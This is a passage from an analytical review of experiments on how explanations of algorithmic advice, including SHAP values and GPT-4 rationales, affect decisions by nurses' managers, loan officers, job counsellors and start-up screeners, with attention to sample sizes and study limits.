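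Every participant used the screen both with and without reasons, in random order, and accepted or declined six suggestions each time. They accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them. On a seven-point scale, their confidence in their decisions was 5.69 without reasons and 5.75 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In the interviews, however, 11 participants called the reasons meaningful and useful, and some said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Three had not noticed the reasons. Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions, but the researchers did not judge whether each one improved the plan, so the study doesn't show whether that was too many or too few.

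### What 16 participants can show

A study this small can easily miss an effect that matters. Rollwagen and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for the difference in accepted suggestions, but if the two counts from each person were moderately correlated (0.5, say), it would run from about 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to about 0.9 more. This means the reasons could have lowered adherence by as much as about 14 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 15. In the bread shop experiment, showing people how the algorithm worked changed adherence by about seven points, which a study of 16 people would probably not detect.

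Large effects can still show up in a study of sixteen people. In a separate part of the study, participants saw forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. When the researchers added a shaded band to show how uncertain each forecast was, confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94, a statistically significant drop. Many participants misread the band. When asked which day was the most uncertain, they often pointed to the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. The sample was large enough to reveal a misunderstanding this common, but too small to estimate how common it would be in other hospitals.

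Some who did understand the band asked what they were supposed to do with it. One experienced planner saw little use in being shown that the program was uncertain, but also said she would plan some spare staff if uncertainty about absences was high. A firm could put that advice on the screen.

Participants who found the system easier to understand also trusted it more. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.71, much higher than the figure of about 0.2 that Atf and Lewis found across 90 studies. But the same people filled in both questionnaires in succession, so anyone who liked the prototype would have rated it highly on both. The figure also seems to pool several rounds of ratings from each person, because the paper marks a correlation of only 0.27 as significant, which would not be possible with 16 separate observations.

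Adding reasons to the advice barely changed either rating. Perceived explainability went from 5.25 to 5.28 and trust from 5.35 to 5.32. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that explaining the advice would make ward managers trust it more.

Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. When the screen showed reasons for the advice, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and replaced checking. That is plausible, but a screen with more text also takes longer to read, and they found no reliable change in the absolute time spent on each part.

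The Siemens heatmap coloured the spot on the board that the worker had to check. A ward manager has to check a suggestion against the plan, but the reasons for it appeared in a separate list. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend showing the reasons in the plan itself, where the manager makes the decision.

Researchers have done larger studies of shift planning, but on other questions. Shia and colleagues (2026), cited by Rollwagen and colleagues, introduced a scheduling system with SHAP explanations for 156 nurses. Scheduling took less time and produced fewer errors, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But these improvements in time and errors came from the whole system, not necessarily from the explanations, and satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to read the explanations.

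### Passing an explanation on

When a manager makes a decision about staff, the people affected often want an explanation too, and the one that convinces the manager may be of little use to them. "Reduction of overstaffing" is a good enough reason for a ward manager scheduling 22 people, but a nurse who loses a shift she wanted will probably ask why she lost it rather than a colleague.

The clearest account of this problem comes from Lee and colleagues' interviews with five bank employees, two of them branch managers, whose software approves or refuses loans. The employees had to tell customers the result but often could not explain it. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could not tell the other why.

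These employees wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. In another part of the project, the researchers asked them to design explanations. The employees designed these for customers rather than for themselves, and included counterfactuals. A rejected job applicant might want the same kind of explanation, such as "You would have been shortlisted if you had held a forklift licence."

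Counterfactuals are easy to repeat to someone else, but in the dashboard experiment, HR managers with low AI literacy answered fewer questions correctly after seeing them (2.36 instead of 2.93). A manager who misunderstands a counterfactual may give an applicant wrong advice, and the applicant might pay for a course because of it. How often this would happen is unknown, because nobody in the experiment had to explain the ranking to anyone else.

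Firms could also send explanations directly to applicants. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, a 2022 survey of recent applicants, found that they strongly wanted explanations and believed employers owed them one. It points out that hiring managers have no time to write to each of the hundreds of applicants a position often attracts, whereas software can produce an explanation in seconds. But the software can only explain its own ranking. If a recruiter read the top 20 applications and rejected 19, the software's explanation would leave out her reasons for rejecting them.

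Managers may be able to explain a decision without being able to change it. Two of the bank managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that employees answer for outcomes that the system decides. They cite Özdemir and colleagues (2026), who found that frontline supervisors take responsibility for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. A better explanation would make awkward conversations easier for these employees but wouldn't give them more control.

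Lee and colleagues interviewed only 16 people, and the kind of system varied with the industry. For example, the banks' systems made the decisions, while the hospitals' systems gave advice. The interviews therefore can't separate the effect of a system's role from that of the workplace. They included no customers, so they show what bank employees would like to tell customers but not whether it would help them.

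### Contesting a decision

Workers may want an explanation to help them challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving the person affected enough information to support a demand that the decision be revoked. This is a stricter test than whether the explanation is clear or helps someone do better next time.

A rejected applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that a forklift licence would have changed the result. If she already has a licence and the software missed it, she can spot the mistake and has grounds for a complaint. If she has no licence, she learns how to improve her chances. But she doesn't learn whether the job really requires one, which she would need to know to argue that the criterion was unfair.

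In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public attitudes to automated decisions, one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others said an explanation might show there was nothing to appeal against, and some said advice on how to improve could matter more.

Complaints about shifts are often about a pattern of assignments. A crew member at a large chain told Lee and colleagues that the scheduling system always seemed to put the same colleague at the bar. He suspected that it favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. An explanation of one day's assignment would not show whether he was right. Suppose a nurse works six of a month's ten weekend night shifts, and the system gives "reduction of understaffing" as the reason each time. That reason may be true for all six shifts, but she still can't tell whether the system shares out the nights fairly.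 To judge that, she would need to know how many nights her colleagues worked and what rules the system uses to decide who works them.

Explaining shifts one at a time may make such a pattern harder to notice. Rollwagen and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made systems seem fairer even when they weren't. A ward manager who has read a sensible reason for every change may believe the plan is fair and tell the nurse so.

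The tracking system at Amazon's warehouses records any gap of more than a few minutes between scans as "time off task", and the worker has to explain it to a manager. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that more than two hours of time off task would mean instant dismissal. The record can be wrong, such as when the system logs someone out of a scanner. Managers can clear it, but workers said they weren't always able to persuade them, and some thought a good relationship with the manager helped.

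Some of these workers did not know at first that the system was tracking them, and many learned from online forums how it calculates their scores. Knowing the method helps them spot and describe errors. Getting an error corrected depends on the manager, who has the authority that the bank employees lacked, so two workers with the same faulty record and the same explanation could get different results.

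Firms could find out what staff need by asking them. The OECD reports that almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management. But according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, these firms mainly consult managers. A firm that asks only ward managers about the shift software might well conclude that "reduction of overstaffing" is a sufficient explanation.

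## Lenders and employment counsellors: whether explanations are read and what they do to beliefs

In the hospital study, three of the 16 participants had not noticed the reasons beside the advice. Most experiments make this unlikely because they show the explanation whether people want it or not, and some test people on it before letting them continue. When researchers let people choose whether to see an explanation, about half decline.

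### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, offered people this choice in a lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). The participants were recruited online to play loan officers, but the $10,000 loans were real, and a private US lender would act on the answers of a randomly chosen participant.

Each participant compared two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower's loan, or override it and approve both. Many could choose beforehand whether to see an explanation of the ratings, and some could also choose whether to see the ratings. Chan's registration of the design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three versions of the explanation. One was a vague description of how a neural network predicts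 risk. Another added SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and a third also included race and gender.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that those paid only on repayment asked for the prediction more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

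Chan sees the avoidance as wilful ignorance. A loan officer who earns more by following the AI can do so with an easier conscience if she doesn't know that it counts a borrower's race against him. People who simply found explanations tedious should have avoided every kind, but the gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. It also faded when he presented the explanation as purely financial.

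People had some reason to expect that knowing how the AI rated borrowers would be awkward. Participants who learned that it rated non-White or female borrowers as riskier were 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both loans, a relative increase of about 41%. These overrides are desirable if loan officers are meant to catch discrimination, but a lender that tracked only how often officers followed the AI would count them as a failure of the explanation.

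Other participants could pay a little to reduce someone else's bonus. They cut the bonuses of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation by an average of 13.3%. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

Participants had at most a dollar at stake and no compliance department to answer to. A bank employee may have much more to gain from a good repayment record and more to fear from an audit, so the 8.8 points are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a bank. A bank could measure the effect by logging how often its loan officers open explanations and checking whether those with repayment bonuses open them less often.

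### Failing to see what an explanation is worth

Conscience can't be the only reason people undervalue explanations, because they also undervalued ones that had nothing to do with fairness. In Chan's second experiment, participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan that an AI labelled high risk. The applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn the main feature behind the label, then did so again after reading a private note explaining that the applicant had spent the gap in an accredited training programme.

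The note should have raised the price, for reasons set out in Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), the registration of this experiment. The model had learned from data in which gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. The note therefore gives the participant grounds to discount the label if the gap is the main reason for it, but changes little if the main reason is something else, such as debt. She can't tell which is the case without the explanation.

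Instead, the average price fell by 25.6%, perhaps because participants felt the note had already told them what they needed to know. Everyone saw the note second, so waning interest could also have lowered the second price. But people who also received a short tutorial on the logic raised their price by 23.7%.

The demand planner with a customer's order for 600 extra filters may likewise not think to ask whether the forecast already includes it. A firm that shows explanations only when planners click a button relies on her to recognise when she needs one. Showing a list of inputs by default and reminding planners to compare it with what they know would be safer.

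### Asking an AI or a human adviser for reasons

In *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, Jenkin, Ovchinnikov and colleagues compared requests for explanations made to human and AI advisers. The 363 participants, all university business students, played hosts on a rental site like Airbnb. According to the Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, the students knew that similar homes had rented at $110 to $170 a night. They chose a price, received a recommendation to raise or lower it, and could ask for an explanation before setting a final price.

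Every recommendation would have increased expected revenue, even when it meant charging less. For example, a host with a 60% chance of a booking at $150 and an 80% chance at $130 would earn $90 on average at the higher price and $104 at the lower one. Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price than advice to raise it, perhaps because they noticed the drop in price more than the better chance of a booking. They resisted a price cut somewhat less when an AI recommended it.

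Only half asked for an explanation, and they asked an AI less often than they asked a human. The researchers suggest this is because people consider an AI more competent with data and doubt that they would understand its explanation. That doubt may matter less now that language models can write explanations in ordinary prose.

Many of those who did ask kept their original price, and Jenkin and colleagues found that seeking an explanation had only a limited effect on adherence to the advice. The explanations may still have been useful, because the students who asked may have been the ones who disagreed most with the advice. They would then have followed it less than the others even if the explanation had moved them partway towards it.

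### A game of lending with and without explanations

Reading an explanation can change people's beliefs about the world as well as their opinion of the AI. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in *Expl(AI)ned*, first with 607 online recruits and then with 153 property professionals.

The online recruits played investors who, in each round, could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. Lending therefore made money on average when the chance of repayment was above one half. The borrowers were real people from an earlier study who had already decided whether to repay.

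Investors knew ten traits of each borrower, such as how patient, agreeable and competitive the borrower was. They made ten decisions on their own, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. During those 20 decisions, all investors saw the prediction, but only one group also saw how much each trait had contributed to it. The contributions came from LIME, a method similar in purpose to SHAP that approximates the model with a simpler one around the case being explained. Finally, all investors judged the first ten borrowers again without any help. They never learned during the game whether they had been right.

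The explanations changed how much weight investors gave to the traits. In the AI's predictions, competitiveness was a strong sign that a borrower would not repay, and investors who saw this more than tripled the weight they gave it. They nearly doubled the weight on patience, which raised the predicted chance of repayment. Agreeableness, the trait they had relied on most, barely affected the AI's predictions, and they reduced its weight by 45%. They also gave the prediction itself 27% less weight than investors who saw no explanation, though the two groups expected the AI to be about equally accurate.

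The table shows how often investors made the choice that earned them the most.

| Information in Bauer and colleagues | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Explanations therefore made decisions worse, because of how investors treated the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, investors with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time and made the right decision 53.5% of the time. Investors without explanations overruled it 21.2% of the time and made the right decision 78.9% of the time. With other borrowers, the two groups overruled favourable predictions about equally often.

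The AI had already taken a borrower's competitiveness into account when it predicted repayment. If an investor read that this trait counted heavily against the borrower and overruled a favourable prediction for that reason, the investor was in effect counting it twice.

Once investors no longer had the AI, the changes in weight lasted only where the explanations had agreed with investors' existing beliefs. Investors still gave more weight to competitiveness and patience than they had at the start, but they went back to giving agreeableness its original weight, even though the explanations had shown 20 times that the AI made little use of it. Bauer and colleagues regard this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it supports an existing belief. Investors who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

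### Property professionals and the Green vote

The second study tested that interpretation more directly. Professionals recruited through a German real-estate association estimated prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The professionals made their estimates alone, with an AI's price predictions, or with both predictions and SHAP values in euros. Before and after this task, they stated how many euros they thought each of the three features added to or took off the price.

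Professionals who saw explanations changed their beliefs about a feature's effect on prices by €299 on average. The change was about €165 with predictions alone and €166 with no AI, so predictions alone had no measurable effect on these beliefs.

Bauer and colleagues describe the change with a simple formula:

$$\text{new belief} = a \times \text{old belief} + (1-a) \times \text{explanation}$$

The larger $1-a$ is, the further someone moves towards the explanation. The researchers counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the professional about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, even if they differed on the amount. In their regression, $1-a$ was about 0.47 for confirming explanations and 0.30 for contradicting ones. For beliefs that professionals held with high confidence, it was 0.45 for confirming explanations and 0.15 for contradicting ones. For less confident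 beliefs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

As an illustration, imagine a lender who is confident that frequent job changes lower a borrower's chance of repaying by 4 percentage points. An AI's explanation puts the effect at −12 points. She moves 45% of the way towards it, and her new belief is

$$0.55 \times (-4) + 0.45 \times (-12) = -7.6$$

She has to judge the next applicant, who also changes jobs often, without the AI. Leaving his job changes aside, she would give him an 80% chance of repaying, and she lends at 75% or above. With her old belief, she would have lowered his chance to 76% and approved the loan. With her new one, she lowers it to 72.4% and refuses. Suppose a colleague had been equally confident that job changers are ambitious and 4 points more likely to repay. If the same explanation moves him only 15% of the way, he still thinks they are 1.6 points more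 likely to repay. The two lenders disagreed by 8 points before the explanation and disagree by 9.2 afterwards. Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations could in this way make a loan decision depend more on which officer handles it, though they didn't measure this in a firm.

Bauer and colleagues show that experts learn selectively from explanations, but it is less clear whether this is irrational. The study compares them with an ideal learner who gives an explanation the same weight whether or not it agrees with her beliefs. But an estate agent with 20 years in Frankfurt who sees an AI get wrong whether a balcony raises or lowers the price might reasonably conclude that the AI is unreliable.

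The carry-over to another market is harder to defend. At the end, without the AI, each professional priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany whose housing market differs greatly from those of Frankfurt and Cologne.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz in Bauer and colleagues (€ per m²) | Low Green vote | High Green vote |
|---|---|---|
| No AI earlier | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | 5,141 | 4,600 |
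| Predictions and explanations earlier | 3,140 | 6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown a high Green vote adding about €652 and a low one taking off about €613, a difference of €1,265. Professionals who had seen them gave estimates almost €3,000 apart for the two kinds of district in Chemnitz, where homes are much cheaper. Each person gave only one estimate, so each average probably rests on 30 people or fewer, and the exact amounts are unreliable. The effect in districts with a high Green vote was only weakly significant. The pattern came from the professionals whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most, as one would expect if they had applied what they had learned from the explanations to Chemnitz. Their estimates were not measurably less accurate than those of the others.

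The Green vote may be higher in central districts and among well-paid residents, and presumably doesn't raise prices by itself. The explanation gives the professional an amount in euros but doesn't show where it applies. A firm that explains predictions for one market might therefore warn staff against using the amounts in another market, especially if they also work there without the software.

### Counsellors who disagreed about graduates

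Unlike the property professionals, who priced flats for an experiment, the counsellors studied by Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* were assessing their own clients at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed there, a counsellor has to judge the risk that the person will still be out of work after a year.

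From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors in six job centres used a machine-learning model that gave each client a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. The researchers randomly chose three of the centres, whose 79 counsellors also saw SHAP explanations. These listed the six factors that had raised the client's risk most for a high rating, the six that had lowered it most for a low rating, and three of each for a medium rating. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it, and the researchers checked the clients' outcomes in December 2021.

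Wan and colleagues suspected that an explanation would do harm if it named a factor that counsellors saw differently from the model. They inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the centres without explanations, rather than asking about them. There, the model tended to rate people with a college education as more likely to stay unemployed, other things being equal, while counsellors tended to lower these people's risk ratings. College education was the only factor on which the model and the counsellors clearly disagreed.

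The main analysis covers 5,728 clients whom the model rated as high risk. Explanations lowered the accuracy of counsellors' final assessments by 3.5 percentage points when they didn't mention college education, and by a further 10.4 points when they did. The study compared these clients with clients in the other centres for whom the same factor would have appeared, so the drop can't be explained just by graduates being harder to assess.

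Most of the extra loss came from cases in which counsellors overruled the model. Overruling a high rating was usually a mistake even without explanations. In a regression that controls for the risk score, overruled ratings were 43 points less accurate than retained ones. For clients whose list would have included college education, the gap was only about 16 points, so counsellors' instincts about graduates seem to have been better than their other reasons for overruling the model. With explanations, the gap for these clients was nearly 28 points. These figures should be read with some caution because counsellors chose which ratings to overrule, and the explanations may have changed which ones they chose as well as how good those decisions were.

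Wan and colleagues think that seeing "college education" on the list drew counsellors' attention to the disagreement and away from the other five factors. A counsellor might lower a graduate's rating without considering that he is 58 and has been out of work for months. This is plausible, but nobody measured what counsellors looked at, whereas the nurse-scheduling study used eye tracking. Counsellors might instead have read all six factors and decided not to trust a model that assessed graduates so oddly.

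Their confidence ratings do suggest that they noticed the disagreement. When college education appeared on the list, counsellors who kept the model's rating were more confident in their assessment by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and those who overruled it were less confident by about 0.16. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović had argued in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), that explanations can give people unwarranted confidence by appearing to validate what they already believe. The later result differs a little because keeping the rating here meant accepting a reason that counsellors tended to reject.

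The study randomised only six centres, and the local job market for graduates may have differed between them. If graduates near the three centres with explanations had found work unusually quickly, the model's high ratings would have been wrong more often there. But counsellors who overruled those ratings would then have been right more often, and the study found the opposite. The pandemic is a more serious concern, because it began during the experiment and probably kept some people out of work whom counsellors had reasonably expected to find a job. The analysis adjusts for the quarter in which a client registered, but not for any different effect of the pandemic on graduates. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, counsellors' beliefs might improve on the model in other circumstances, and an employment service can't know in advance whether they will.

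In the lending game, investors overruled good predictions because the explanation strengthened a belief they already held. In the job centres, explanations did harm when they contradicted a belief the counsellor already held. In both cases, people reacted to one listed factor and gave too little weight to a prediction that was already based on that factor and all the others. A Siemens worker could check a heatmap by looking at the part of the board it marked, but a counsellor has no quick way to check whether a degree raises a particular client's risk.

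Wan and colleagues propose telling counsellors why the model associates college education with long unemployment, and showing them afterwards where they and the model went wrong, but they tested neither idea. The counsellors received no feedback during the experiment. Even if they had, they would have had to wait a year to learn whether a client they had moved out of the high-risk group had found a job.

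## Screening proposals at MIT Solve: written rationales from a language model

When "college education" appeared on a client's list, that factor had in fact raised the client's risk score, whatever the counsellors thought of it. A language model's written rationale can be persuasive and still omit whatever decided the recommendation, because the model generates the rationale as it does any other text, one word at a time, following patterns in its training data.

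Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the 2024 version of a study that they have since revised, tested such rationales at MIT Solve, a programme that funds start-ups working on social problems. It had over 2,200 applicants in 2024. Staff usually screen out about half of the proposals before outside judges read the rest, and they go through five questions in order:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
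2. Does the solution exist at least as a prototype?
3. Does it address the challenge?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

Staff regard the middle three questions as factual and the first and last as subjective.

GPT-4 assessed each proposal on each question, using examples of passes and failures from the previous year. It wrote out some reasoning, summarised it, and then estimated the percentage chance that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers treated anything below 75% as a recommendation to reject, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. A proposal with 70% for quality therefore got a "fail", although GPT-4 had rated it more likely than not to pass. The cut-off caused that rejection, but a rationale written before the percentage would hardly have mentioned it. Lane and colleagues warn that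 the percentages aren't true probabilities, and that GPT-4 might give a different verdict if asked again.

A firm can test some rationales. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes one method. When a language model rejects an option for lacking some fact, the tester adds that fact and asks again. If GPT-4 rejected a proposal for having no prototype, MIT Solve could add a sentence describing one and see whether the verdict changed. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length instead would show whether any extra text had the same effect. The method doesn't work well for a rationale such as "not good enough", because no single sentence would supply what is missing.

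### What the rationales changed

The experiment took place in spring 2024 with 48 proposals, which the researchers drew at random from 531 entries to a challenge on health equity. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, whom the researchers counted as experts. The other 156 "community screeners" were students, most of them business undergraduates.

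Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or its recommendations with rationales. All screeners could read the full application and an AI-generated summary, so they had some help from AI even in the condition without advice. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, whether or not they had seen it.

| GPT-4's recommendation in Lane and colleagues | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
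|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Seeing GPT-4's recommendation made a large difference in every case. Adding the rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, where it raised agreement by a further 12 percentage points. Experts and students responded to these rejections in much the same way.

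Screeners could check a rationale's factual claims against the application. If GPT-4 wrote that there was no prototype, they could look for one, much as the Siemens workers could look at the part of the board that the heatmap marked. They couldn't check in the same way whether a proposal was good enough, which may be why the rationale influenced them more on that question. But screeners also disagreed with GPT-4 most often about subjective rejections, so the rationale had more opportunities to change their minds.

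Time pressure probably mattered too. Screeners had two and a half minutes per proposal, set by a timer. GPT-4's rationales were about 200 words long, apparently for each criterion, and reading five of them at an ordinary pace would take around four minutes. Few screeners could have read them all and checked them against the application.

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. For every 2.7-fold increase in clicks, the odds of passing the proposal rose by 33% relative to the trend among unaided screeners. The researchers see this as an early sign of "AI interaction expertise", a skill in questioning AI advice that is distinct from subject knowledge.

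The clicks are weak evidence for such a skill, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to engage more closely. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that a screener who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have looked for material to justify passing the proposal. Across the experiment, more clicking was associated with more rejections. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds without a rationale, people who clicked more tended to agree with it.

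### How the conclusions changed between versions

The 2024 version emphasised that AI advice made screeners stricter, with rejections 9 percentage points more likely. Screeners passed 68% of proposals without advice, 62% when they saw only the AI's recommendation and 57% when they also saw its rationale. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that version, described AI as a possible "source of rigor" and advice with rationales as particularly effective.

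Stricter screening is better only if the additional rejections are right. The 2024 version included some evidence on this, from a supplementary analysis of external judges' ratings. Screeners who saw only recommendations selected better proposals than either of the other groups.

By 2025 the possible loss of human oversight had become the main theme. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners, but that rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone. They based this on in-depth expert evaluations of the proposals, according to the working-paper abstract, which Ethical Psychology reprinted that August. They added that rationales may have led screeners to reject more proposals with high potential.

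The 2026 version goes further, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). It finds that recommendations improved decisions on their own but not when they came with rationales. The rationales "substantially" increased false negatives, which are proposals that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, where a screener correctly overrules bad advice. Wright gives no figures for either effect.

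An invented example shows how a rationale could cancel out the benefit of a recommendation. Suppose the panel would advance 50 of 100 proposals. The numbers in the table match the pass rates in the experiment, but the split between the two kinds of error is made up.

| Invented example, 100 proposals | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals advanced | 68 | 62 | 57 |
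| Wrongly advanced | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Wrongly rejected | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| All errors | 34 | 30 | 33 |

With the rationale, screeners make almost the same total number of errors as they did without any AI, but they reject five more good proposals. Nobody will read those proposals again, whereas outside judges will read any weak proposal that gets through and can still turn it down. A firm might welcome the same shift towards caution in work such as fraud detection, where missing a suspicious case may cost more than investigating a harmless one.

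Both versions draw on the same experiment, so the 2026 version offers a different reading of the data rather than a second result. Both found that rationales increased agreement with GPT-4's rejections and did not produce better decisions than recommendations alone. They differ more on whether rationales eliminated the whole benefit of AI advice, since in the 2025 version both AI groups still did better than the unaided group.

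### The panel's judgment and the age of the model

The study counts a rejection as wrong if it went against the experts' verdict. There were four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the 2026 version by the consultancy Okoone. They presumably judged the proposals more carefully than someone with two and a half minutes, but experts can also be wrong about new ideas, and no version of the study compares their verdicts with how the start-ups later fared. If the experts shared GPT-4's preference for conventional proposals, the study would understate how many promising ones were rejected because of the rationales.

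Wright and Okoone both describe the 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, although more than two-thirds were students. The main result doesn't depend on this, since experts responded to subjective rejections in much the same way. The comparison of pass rates doesn't show how often experts alone were right to overrule GPT-4.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may give much better advice on proposals. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) covers a contest in which forecasters compared 30 technology ventures raising money on Kickstarter and predicted which of each pair would raise more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a new model, ordered nearly four in five pairs correctly, while the best of the human forecasters ordered about three in five correctly. The humans included 346 experienced managers. Combined human and AI forecasts were less accurate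 than the AI's alone.

Kickstarter pledges are a real outcome rather than a panel's opinion, but they measure popularity with backers, not whether a health project would help anyone. With advice this good, many of the overrides that a rationale discouraged would have been mistakes, so greater compliance could improve decisions. But a better model may also write more convincing reasons for its remaining errors, which would make those errors harder to catch. Repeating the MIT Solve experiment with a current model would show which effect is larger.

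### Later experiments on language-model explanations

In an experiment with clear right answers, rationales again made people follow the AI more without making them more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people recruited online to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a rationale that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

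Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the rationales became more persuasive. The rationales also didn't change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when they saw the neutral rationale. The increase with the persuasive one was borderline, and the extremely persuasive one, which tended to exaggerate, may have put people off. A firm therefore can't expect to solve the problem by telling its software to write neutrally.

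In an exploratory analysis, rationales increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones, which may explain why greater reliance didn't raise accuracy. Unlike the screeners at MIT Solve, these participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive rationales. Among those who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 24% of those who saw the extremely persuasive rationale, but that difference could be due to chance.

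GPT-4o made these predictions itself. A rationale might be more useful if a language model wrote it from feature importance calculated by another method. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which stories based on SHAP values greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not affect whether they agreed with the model.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested explanations of this type with 128 people. Participants saw charts, such as SHAP plots and heatmaps, from seven decision scenarios, with and without a language model's written explanation. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI by 0.26 points. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most. The experiment did not test whether people actually understood the charts, so it is unclear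 whether the extra trust was justified.

A study of energy forecasts by Lukassen and colleagues gives a reason to test such text on unusual cases. In one task, the researchers corrupted the data behind a forecast and asked two language models to judge whether the forecast was reliable. The models appeared less able to spot unreliable forecasts when they read a prose explanation, because the prose offered plausible reasons for the strange inputs. A demand planner faces a similar risk if a data error doubles last week's sales figure and the software writes a fluent paragraph about strong demand. But the same two models had written the explanations, so people might be harder or easier to reassure. The effect of the prose on confidence was also less clear than the overall result suggests. When the models estimated the size of a forecast's error and already had all the figures, adding prose raised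 their confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

Professional knowledge may help people use a rationale. DHInsights describes a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses compared with the AI's prediction alone. With the explanations, however, the physicians' confidence better predicted whether they were right. This could be valuable in a hospital or a firm, because people who know when they are unsure can ask a colleague. The experts at MIT Solve also had professional knowledge, but they were judging whether an idea was good enough, and they were working under time pressure.

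### Asking for a judgment before showing the advice

Several MIT Solve screeners suggested in interviews that they should form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. Lane and colleagues like the idea but did not test it in their experiment, and they note that it would take more time and effort.

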